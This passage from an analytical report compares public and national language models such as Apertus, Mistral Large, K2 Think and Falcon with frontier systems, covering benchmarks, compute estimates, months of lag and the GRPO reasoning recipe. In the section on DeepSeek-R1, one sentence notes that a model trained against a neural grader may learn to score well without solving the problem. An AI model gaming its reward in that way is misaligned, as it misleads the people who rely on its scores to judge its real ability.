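| INCLUDE | 54.8 | 48.8 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| Knowledge (average of seven tests) | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 |

The larger Apertus trails Llama 3.1 70B by about a point in language understanding when HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, is excluded. The two appear to match when it is included, but Llama 3.1 70B scored lower on HellaSwag than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which suggests a problem with the measurement.

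On knowledge tests, Apertus was slightly ahead of Llama on average at 8 billion parameters but almost eight points behind at 70 billion. Going from the small model to the large one added 13.5 points for Llama and only two for Apertus. On questions about Switzerland, the larger Apertus did worse than the smaller one.

This pattern makes two obvious explanations, multilingual training and the data rules, less likely. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English, which should have weakened its English. But a small model has less room for many languages than a large one, as the Jais developers found with Arabic and English, so this effect should have been worse in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the larger one. The data rules applied equally to both sizes.

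A developer can evidently get much more out of a larger model with public text. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle also published the training data for OLMo 2, its English-centred model, whose MMLU score rose from 60.5 at 7 billion parameters to 71.9 at 32 billion. Even on Global-MMLU, the 32-billion-parameter version came within a point of Apertus 70B. These results are evidence against a more careful version of the data explanation, which is that large models can remember more and so gain more from the books and other material that Apertus left out.

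Hernández-Cano and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the larger Apertus model's peak learning rate, one-eleventh of the smaller model's, was too low, so the model was still learning slowly when training ended. Lowering the rate at the end of pretraining usually raises scores noticeably, as it did for the smaller model, but the larger model's scores hardly changed. The team's schedule was too tight to work out how the rate should change with model size or to try other values on a large model.

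The choice of training procedure made this harder. The team replaced AdamW with AdEMAMix, which keeps a longer memory of past corrections and which nobody had used on a language model this large. Combined with a new activation function and other changes, AdEMAMix let a 3-billion-parameter model reach the loss of a standard design with 30–40% fewer tokens. When the team retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on OLMo 2's own text, it matched OLMo 2 with 30% fewer tokens. But that trial also had several early loss spikes, which the team thought a lower learning rate would have reduced. Anyone who had seen them would have been tempted to be cautious with the main run, which the team could afford only once.

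If the hypothesis is right, Apertus is better evidence of a skill barrier than most national models. The team beat published recipes in small trials, had nearly as much compute as Meta, and lost its advantage because of a setting it could not look up. But more time would probably have solved the problem. Jais's developers had used published formulas to scale settings from small models to a large one, and a few trials at an intermediate size might have exposed the mistake. Nobody has retrained Apertus at a higher learning rate, so the hypothesis remains a guess.

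### Post-training widened the gap

The team compared its post-trained model with Llama 3.3 70B, a later release than the Llama 3.1 in the table above.

| Skill (test) | Apertus 70B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 59.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 94.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 |
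| Coding (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 90.8 |
| Cultural knowledge (average of five tests) | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 70.1 |

On MMLU, Llama's lead over Apertus grew from 11 points before post-training to 18 after it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because both the testing method and the version of Llama changed. But Apertus was furthest behind in mathematics, coding and science, where post-training tends to matter most.

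Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Apertus had not. The method was public by then, so the team left it out more because of time and priorities than a lack of know-how. The way the team trained the model to prefer better answers is unlikely to have weakened its results. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta used direct preference optimization, a fairly simple method, for Llama 3. The Swiss team tried the same method and found that a newer one, developed by some of its own members, worked better on the 70-billion-parameter model.

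Apertus beat Llama at translating Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. It scored 44.7 to Llama's 35.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating the standard written form into German. The team had added about 46,000 Romansh examples in post-training.

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that some early users called the model "unusable" within weeks of its release, a harsher verdict than its benchmark results suggested. In July 2026, ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released Apertus 1.5, which improved reasoning and tool use and could process images and sound. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that the team continued pretraining the old models, adding 2 trillion tokens to the larger one and 4 trillion to the smaller. Ibrahim judges that the new version is closing the gap with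 rivals but remains weak on key tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### Other public models in Europe

Like Apertus, other public European models rely on academic teams, public supercomputers and text in many languages. One is Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter model from Germany's OpenGPT-X project. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) compares it with models of similar size on translated tests. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest average in six widely spoken languages, including German, while Teuken led in 15 smaller ones such as Estonian and Slovak. In the Apertus team's tests of school mathematics, a version of Teuken scored 38.1%, compared with 84.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

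EuroLLM, which is separate from another EU-backed effort called OpenEuroLLM, has done better. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a 22-billion-parameter model supported by EU research grants, Portuguese recovery funds and the EU's shared supercomputers. In the Swiss team's tests, a preview of the model nearly matched Apertus 70B, averaging 50.2 against 51.4 on the six benchmarks that the team had not used during development. It scored higher in competition mathematics, 38.0 to 30.8. EuroLLM-22B is less than a third as large, so these results again suggest that Apertus 70B fell short of what its size allowed.

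The Apertus team trained its model on EuroLLM's multilingual instructions, and both teams have released their data and code. Apertus stands out mainly for its scale, and its lead over the smaller public models is modest for the compute it used.

### Translation in Ticino

The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino runs a version of Apertus in its own data centre to translate confidential documents, a task that does not require a frontier model. Its staff handle these documents in several languages and previously had to remove sensitive details by hand before using an online translator. A local company, Artificialy, tuned the 8-billion-parameter Apertus for translation, and about 100 employees were to test it first.

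EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives Artificialy's test results. The small Apertus scored 90% before tuning and 94% after it, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%. CNAS cites this as a case of a model behind the frontier doing a job better than Llama. The finished tool did, but Llama Scout had not been tuned for the task, and Apertus was slightly worse before tuning. The canton could probably have tuned another downloadable model to a similar standard and kept its documents just as private. Its officials also cared that they could inspect how developers had trained Apertus and on what text.

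### Mistral's quick start

Artificialy's translation tool previously ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, where he had co-written the Chinchilla paper, which appeared too late to help BLOOM. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on the first LLaMA.

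Their first model, with 7 billion parameters, came out about five months later, in September. Mistral claimed that the model beat others twice its size. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, an investor's profile of the company, reports that President Emmanuel Macron praised Mistral in December as "French genius", and that by January 2024 the company had hired over half of the team behind LLaMA.

Mistral's quick start would be expected if people take know-how with them when they change employers. Its founders had recently chosen data and settings for models of this size, so they did not have to work out how. But a small model takes little compute, and experienced founders also find it easier to raise money, so speed alone is not enough to tell how much of the advantage was skill.

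Meta lost much of the LLaMA team and still released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Either enough other people at Meta had the necessary skills, or its records, software and computing power made up for the loss of those who left. TII lost its Falcon engineers at about the same time and moved to smaller models, though probably for other reasons.

### Where Mistral Large 4 stood

Mistral's flagship models grew quickly. NC-Bench's *Mistral AI* dates the first Mistral Large to February 2024 and the second to that July. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3* lists the third with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and no reasoning mode, although Mistral had already trained a separate reasoning model, Magistral. In *Mistral 3*, Mistral AI promised results on par with closed models.

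Mistral Large 4 was still a preview in October 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the finished version is dated 5 November, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the preview 25 and the finished model 26 on its Intelligence Index. If these scores come from the same version of the index as ITHome's December figures, Mistral scored well above SK Telecom's A.X K2 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 but reached only about 40% of the leader's score.

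Mistral and Apertus differ more clearly in funding than in pretraining compute. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 NVIDIA GB300 chips near Paris and has a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. The main Apertus run would have cost roughly $12 million to $24 million at $2 to $4 per chip-hour. But the two models' pretraining compute may be similar, because Mistral Large 4 uses fewer parameters per token than Apertus 70B and would have needed about 21.6 trillion training tokens to match it.

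Mistral's spending beyond pretraining could matter more. It covers trial runs, reinforcement learning and staff who stay from one model to the next. The Swiss team considered a mixture-of-experts design, which Mistral uses, but had not tested it enough to risk it in the main run. With more time and trials, it might have adopted that design and found a better learning rate. Mistral also does not face the same data rules, but outsiders cannot tell how much that helps because it does not publish its training data.

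Mistral's founders brought current knowledge from two leading laboratories in 2023, but three years later the company still trailed the frontier by a wide margin. Mistral may lack methods that the leaders have developed since then, or it may have much less compute. Its new chips could narrow the compute gap, but it is unclear how many were running in time to train Mistral Large 4.

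## K2 Think and the spread of reasoning recipes after DeepSeek-R1

Teaching an existing model to reason better costs much less than the large pretraining runs that Mistral and the Swiss team each had to pay for. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for doing this, along with a model, DeepSeek-R1, that it judged comparable to OpenAI's o1. Sarvam released a model trained in a similar way in May, and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think in September. These two releases are a good test of how much a newcomer can learn from a written recipe.

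### What DeepSeek published

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released one, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, showed that a fairly simple kind of reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, on problems whose answers a program could check, either by comparing mathematical answers with the correct ones or by running the model's code on test cases. They avoided using another neural network as the grader because, with enough training, a model may learn to score well with such a grader without solving the problem.

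GRPO, the algorithm that Sarvam and Motif later used, turns these rewards into changes to the model. DeepSeek had introduced it in 2024. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

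Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If three answers were right, each would get 0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

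GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A model that solves a problem on a fifth of its attempts will produce both right and wrong answers in 59% of groups of four. At a success rate of 1%, under 4% of groups are mixed, and nearly all the computation is wasted. This is probably why Sarvam got its best results from problems that its model solved about a fifth of the time.

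DeepSeek-V3-Base started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, a 30-question American school mathematics competition. After thousands of training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, reached 71.0% without having seen any worked solutions in post-training. But its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so the team built R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Next it had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning covered a wider range of tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek could use neural graders in this last round because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid.

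DeepSeek also used distillation, fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models on step-by-step reasoning traces that R1 generated. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Distillation worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the same model.

### What DeepSeek left out

The January version of the report had no section on the questions DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning or the software that ran the training, though both matter. The software has to generate thousands of long answers, check them and update the model without leaving expensive chips idle.

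A later, much longer version describes some of this. It lists about 146,000 questions by type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 66,000 general requests. It also explains how the software runs slow checks, such as code tests, while the model is still writing other answers, and how it moves models out of the chips' memory between steps.

The later version also gives scores after each stage. After the first stage, R1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero, and it reached 79.8% after the remaining stages. A team that followed the January instructions might have seen that low first score and thought it had made a mistake.

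Another addition compares GRPO with PPO, the older algorithm it replaced. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. Guo and colleagues found that PPO did much worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when one setting was left at its default of 0.95, but nearly as well when it was set to 1.0. This default in public software, like the starting values that BigScience took from NVIDIA's code, could easily have misled a newcomer.

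By September 2025, other developers had filled part of the gap with several open projects that applied this kind of training to mathematics and code, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1 and DeepCoder. A newcomer could also use verl, a public software library for reinforcement learning.

### How MBZUAI built K2 Think

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think on 9 September 2025. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) explains that MBZUAI's team started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek had used in January. They chose it because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would come from their own additions.

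The team first fine-tuned Qwen on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public dataset of reasoning traces from another developer's model, AM-Thinking-v1. The score on AIME 2024 rose to about 79%, with most of the gain in the first half of a single pass through the data. DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model had scored about seven points lower, probably because better traces had since become available.

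The team next ran GRPO in verl on Guru, MBZUAI's collection of nearly 92,000 checkable problems in six fields, which raised the score to 86%. In the finished system, an outside model first wrote a short plan for each problem, K2 Think answered three times, and an outside model compared the answers in pairs to choose the best. This raised the score to 91%, and most of the final gain came from the three attempts.

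Several of the team's experiments failed in ways the published recipes did not cover. Reinforcement learning improved the AIME 2024 score by nearly 40% when the team started from the plain Qwen model, but by only 5% in a comparable run from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model still finished well ahead, but its gains levelled off early and sometimes reversed. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning had left it less able to try other ways of solving a problem.

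Many other developers saved computing by limiting answer length early in reinforcement learning and raising the limit later. When MBZUAI's team tried this, with limits of 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens, the model ended up worse than it was before reinforcement learning. It had learned from traces of up to 32,000 tokens, and the lower limit seems to have disrupted its reasoning. The team also tried more than 30 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question, with negligible gains. Teams discover such results, like Motif's problem with hyper-connections, by running published methods in their own conditions.

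### How good K2 Think was

At the launch, MBZUAI (2025) claimed that K2 Think outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times its size. The claim is based on average scores across four mathematics tests. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as K2 Think, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about four times as many. The last row of the table is calculated from the scores above it.

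| Test | Questions | K2 Think | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 82.5 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 73.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 173 | 60.7 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| Average, counting each question equally | 263 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Average, counting each test equally | – | 76.6 | 78.5 | 77.8 |

K2 Think had the highest published average only because two-thirds of the questions came from Omni-MATH-Hard. DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on the other three tests, and both rivals average higher if each test counts equally.

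The comparison also gave K2 Think three attempts at each question and an outside model's help in choosing between them, while its rivals answered once. Without this help and the planning step, K2 Think's published average would have been 63.6, below both larger models and the 65.8 of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA. Cheng and colleagues do not name the outside models, so it is hard to judge how much those models contributed to the final score. Cheng and colleagues report that planning shortened answers by up to 12%, but they count only the final answer. The system writes three, so it probably generates close to 90,000 tokens for each of the hardest problems.

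K2 Think did less well outside mathematics. The team wrote that the model significantly outperformed the smaller gpt-oss-20b in coding, by 64.0 to 42.2, but their own table lists gpt-oss-20b at 73.2. The 42.2 is the score of a Qwen model in the next row.

The training data may also have been contaminated with test questions or close copies of them. When MBZUAI released the next version of K2 Think, it listed among its improvements to Guru the removal of questions that appear in important tests. This is a reason to treat the 2025 scores with caution, though it doesn't prove that the first version had trained on those questions.

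K2 Think was probably a good reasoning model for its size and about as good as others built from similar parts. The scores don't support the claim that clever post-training had made up for a twentyfold difference in size.

### Replacing the Qwen base

MBZUAI then replaced Alibaba's model with its own. It had trained the 65-billion-parameter K2-65B in 2024, and it released the 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 in December 2025. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (January 2026) describes a reasoning model built on K2-V2 and calls it "fully sovereign".

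K2-V2's developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions and to reason. After this fine-tuning, it nearly matched the original K2 Think on MBZUAI's reasoning tests, though it is more than twice as large. Further reinforcement learning added four points on the Artificial Analysis index, raised the score for reasoning over long texts from 33% to 53%, and cut the hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge from 89% to 52%.

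By then the team had changed GRPO in several ways. It had removed the standard penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. GRPO also limits how much more likely an answer can become in one update, and the team set that limit at 28%. To get more varied answers, it raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 1.2, having found that the text started to become unstable above about that level. The team updated the model only on answers it had just written, because older answers can make training unstable. MBZUAI released the code and these settings.

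Training lasted about 250 steps, compared with thousands for R1-Zero. MBZUAI noted growing evidence that longer training keeps helping, so the model's remaining weaknesses may have come more from limited time and computing power than from a lack of know-how.

The word "sovereign" needs some qualification. MBZUAI says it used only data it had curated itself, but it did not write all of that data. Some of the science questions came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, which built K2 Think, also has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, which MBZUAI (2026) says let it draw talent from the world's leading AI centres. K2-V2 therefore shows that an Emirati institution could organise and pay for pretraining without a foreign base model, but not that it could do so without experienced people from abroad.

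In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI called it the largest fully open release in history and said every model came with its training data and code. But according to *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the largest model's download page, the data and training code were still to come.

The 32-billion-parameter Horizon model is the same size as the first K2 Think but does not use Alibaba's weights. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* compares an early version of Horizon with Qwen3.8-27B, a recent and slightly smaller Alibaba model. Horizon scored 82.3% on graduate-level science questions, against Qwen's 90.5%, and 36.6% on command-line tasks, against Qwen's 79.8%. Horizon beat IBM's Granite 4.2 on both tests, so it was not weak for its size. But MBZUAI got close to the best open models in 2025 partly because it started from one of Alibaba's.

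### What the fast uptake shows

The table gives the time from R1's publication to each release. A model's own developer made the base model unless the table names another.

| Model | Months after R1 | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Training on other developers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 4 | Mistral Small | A form of GRPO | Yes |
| K2 Think | 8 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | Yes |
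| K2 Think V2 | 12 | K2-V2 | Modified GRPO | Unclear |
| Motif 3 | 18 | Motif 3, before post-training | GRPO for six specialists | Probably, through NVIDIA's data |

These times are upper limits on how long it took to learn the method, because a team may have had it working months before its release. Motif's date mostly reflects the schedule of the Korean competition. The two quickest teams started from another developer's base model.

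The models that followed R1 are good evidence that a written recipe can spread quickly. Teams in India, the UAE and South Korea all used GRPO in finished models within 18 months of R1, and MBZUAI credits published methods, data and software. Recipes also spread more easily because post-training, like continued pretraining, is cheap enough for a team to start again after a failed experiment.

However, the recipe works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this ability partly to pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added those answers deliberately. This training let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then selected the good ones. A country that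 knows GRPO but cannot train or obtain a good base model will gain little from it.

Distillation complicates the evidence further, because a team can release a strong reasoning model without knowing how to produce the traces that made it strong. On AIME 2024, MBZUAI's own reinforcement learning added about seven points to a model that already scored 79% after training on borrowed traces. With up to 128 attempts at each question, the fine-tuned model solved about 28 of the 30 and plain Qwen solved far fewer, so the traces did more than make Qwen's existing abilities more reliable. The developers of K2 Think V2 and Motif 3 also pretrained the base models, which makes those two releases better evidence of their developers' skill than K2 Think and Sarvam-M.

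DeepSeek had no recipe from OpenAI to follow, but it matched o1 on AIME 2024 about four months after OpenAI released o1's first version. Knowing that long reasoning worked may have helped, as MacKenzie argued that such knowledge helped later nuclear programmes. But DeepSeek also had a strong base model, its own reinforcement-learning algorithm and the people who had built both. Newcomers without those advantages had to wait for DeepSeek to publish, and OpenAI kept improving its models in the meantime. On the average that MBZUAI chose for its launch, K2 Think scored 68.0 and OpenAI's o3 scored 68.7, but GPT-5, which was already out, scored 80.2.

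## How far the models trailed, in months and in compute

K2 Think almost matched OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier, on the average score that MBZUAI chose for its launch. Those five months are a calendar lag, the time a developer takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier does. Calendar lag is distinct from compute efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. A newcomer that spends heavily may have a short lag despite poor efficiency, and one that starts late with few chips may be efficient despite a long lag.

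Since BLOOM, the best national models have probably moved closer to the frontier in months. In training compute, they have fallen much further behind.

### Calculating a lag in months

If a developer releases a model on date D and the model scores S, its lag is

lag = D − T(S),

where T(S) is the date on which any model first scored at least S. Counting only open-weight models in T(S) gives the lag behind the best open model.

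yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. For the 23 models that set a new record among open models, the lag ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index. Motif's 12.7-billion-parameter model scored 45 in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Motif 3, which is 25 times as large, scored 47 the following August, but Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in between, so the two-point difference understates the gain.

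The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for longer comparisons because it combines many benchmarks into one scale covering early 2023 to 2026. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly.

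Four months is therefore a demanding yardstick for a national model, since only the best open models meet it, and only on general tests.

A month of lag also doesn't always mean the same gap in capability. On Epoch's index, OpenAI gained only three points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, then 21 points in the 15 months to GPT-5. A developer three points behind GPT-4o in the spring of 2024 was more than a year behind, but at the later pace the same gap would have been about two months.

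### The lags from BLOOM to Motif 3

No single index covers every national model, so the table uses the best available measure for each. Bracketed figures show how much the lag would change if the model's true score were at either end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

| Model | Released | Measure | Months behind the frontier | Months behind the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | English tests (HELM) | about 25 | about 2 |
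| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | Epoch's index | 6–18 | 2 (0–6) |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Epoch's index | 5 (0–16) | 0 (0–2) |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Epoch's index | 8 (5–15) | 4 (0–9) |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | MMLU | 33–42 | about 24 |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | Mathematics only | about 5 | 0–1 |
| Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | at least 7 | at least 7 |
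| Motif 3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | at least 4, perhaps 6–8 | at least 1 |

BLOOM roughly matched GPT-3 in English, so its lag is measured from GPT-3's release. Meta's OPT-175B, which researchers could download on request, was slightly better than BLOOM and had appeared two months earlier.

Falcon-180B's range is wide because Epoch's index seems to include no closed model older than GPT-4. The formula would put the smaller Falcon-40B one day behind the frontier, because Epoch dates it to the day after GPT-4's release. Falcon-180B was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had offered GPT-3.5 models since March 2022, so its true lag was probably closer to a year than six months.

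The Apertus figure is unfavorable because it is based on MMLU, where the model was weak. After post-training, Apertus scored 69.6, just below GPT-3.5's 70.0 and the 70.6 that Falcon-180B had reached two years earlier. The teams tested their models in different ways, so a one-point difference means little. On tests of everyday inference, Apertus would look much more current.

The gap between March and July 2026 is a firm lower limit on Motif 3's lag. GPT-5.4 had scored at least 51 by March, and Motif released its model, which scored 47, in July. The frontier's later pace, a rise from about 51 to 60 between March and June, allows a rough guess at when it first passed 47. If it had been rising at between half that pace and the full pace before March, it passed 47 between early December and mid-January. The other Korean entrants scored between 31 and 37, so their lags were at least as long as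 Motif 3's.

The best national model of the year trailed the frontier by about two years in 2022 and by perhaps half a year in 2026. Most of that improvement had happened by 2024, and the later figures show no clear trend. Part of the improvement may also come from the growing number of projects, because when dozens release models, the luckiest or most skilful will come closer to the frontier than BLOOM did, even if the typical project has not improved. On MMLU, Apertus was further behind than BLOOM had been on English tests.

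### Counting the compute

A standard estimate of the compute needed to pretrain a model is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six operations. Epoch AI uses the same product to estimate the compute of models whose developers have published N and D.

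| Model | Active parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
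| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 11.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

These compute figures are accurate to within about 25%. Epoch AI lists 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3.1 70B, and the Swiss team estimates 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Apertus.

The planned hardware is also consistent with the formula's estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a plan for about 70 days of pretraining on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips, or 860,000 chip-hours. At a theoretical 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have done 7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The formula's estimate is 23% of that, a believable figure for a large mixture-of-experts model.

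In 2022 Google's PaLM used about 6.5 times as much training compute as BLOOM. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5.5 times as much as Falcon-180B. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is ten times the compute of Apertus, which came out a month after GPT-5, and 67 times that of Motif 3, which came out almost a year after GPT-5. GPT-4.5, one of the largest training runs on Epoch's list, used nearly 400 times as much compute as Motif 3.

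Motif 3 was nevertheless closer to the frontier in months than BLOOM had been. So newcomers must have been getting much more from each unit of compute, by using better public methods, better public data or other developers' models.

### How efficiently Falcon used its compute

One measure of a newcomer's efficiency is how much compute an established developer would have needed to reach the same score. Falcon is the best case for this comparison because Meta released models of similar sizes within weeks of it. The scores are from Epoch's index.

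| Model | Released | Compute | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 4.0 × 10²² | 95.6 | 88.6–100.3 |
| Falcon-7B | April 2023 | 6.3 × 10²² | 93.9 | 88.4–98.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 106.6 | 104.1–109.7 |
| Falcon-40B | March 2023 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 103.5 | 100.1–108.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.1 | 109.1–116.8 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.1 | 106.8–117.3 |

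From the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, scores rose about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Falcon-180B scored two points below Llama 2 70B, a score that Meta would have needed about 6 × 10²³ operations to reach at that rate. Falcon used 3.8 × 10²⁴, about six times as many. Given Epoch's range for Falcon's score, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 12.

The two smaller Falcon models were much closer to Meta's, but TII's engineers fell further behind when they scaled up. Falcon-180B took 16 times as much compute as Falcon-40B and scored less than eight points higher, whereas Meta's curve would predict a gain of about 18.

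The Swiss Apertus models also trailed. If the relationship between compute and score that Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro also holds for MMLU, the smaller Apertus's MMLU score before post-training corresponded to about 1.25 times less compute than the smaller Llama 3.1's. For the larger Apertus, the shortfall was about 4.5 times.

Two newcomers matched an experienced developer at small scale but fell behind at large scale, which suggests a role for tacit knowledge, since experience should matter most in large runs. But Meta later had the same trouble. Its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used almost five times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter version and gained only 3.5 points. Falcon's training text also contained little code, which would hurt its score on an index that includes programming and mathematics. It would take several more large first attempts to establish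 the pattern.

### Why the date matters

In February 2024 Google released Gemma 7B, which matched Falcon-180B's score on Epoch's index with a twelfth of the compute. Google had almost six more months of published research and public data to draw on, an advantage any later team would have, so a direct comparison would overstate Google's skill relative to TII's.

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. Epoch's figures suggest a faster pace for one level of capability. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 with a seventh of the compute in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4 came out. That is a gain of nearly fivefold a year. At those rates, efficiency would have multiplied by 1.7 to 2.1 between Falcon-180B and Gemma 7B, leaving a sixfold or sevenfold difference to explain.

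Comparing Falcon with Llama 2 largely avoids this problem, since they came only seven weeks apart and both teams could read the same papers. The comparison gives a roughly sixfold handicap, which happens to match what remains of Gemma's advantage after correcting for time.

BLOOM matched GPT-3 two years later, using about a quarter more compute. The same-date comparison is with Meta's OPT-175B, which used about as much compute as BLOOM and did only slightly better in English. Both teams had followed the same mistaken advice about model size, so most of BLOOM's apparent inefficiency was common to the whole field.

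Apertus came out 13 months after Llama 3.1 70B, so the Swiss team had an extra year of research to use. If compute efficiency improves threefold per year, Apertus's shortfall against what a skilled team could have done in September 2025 would be about 15-fold rather than 4.5-fold. This estimate is uncertain because it applies an average rate of progress to one team and one test. It does show that comparing models at equal compute, without adjusting for release date, favors the later model.

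### What the compute figures leave out

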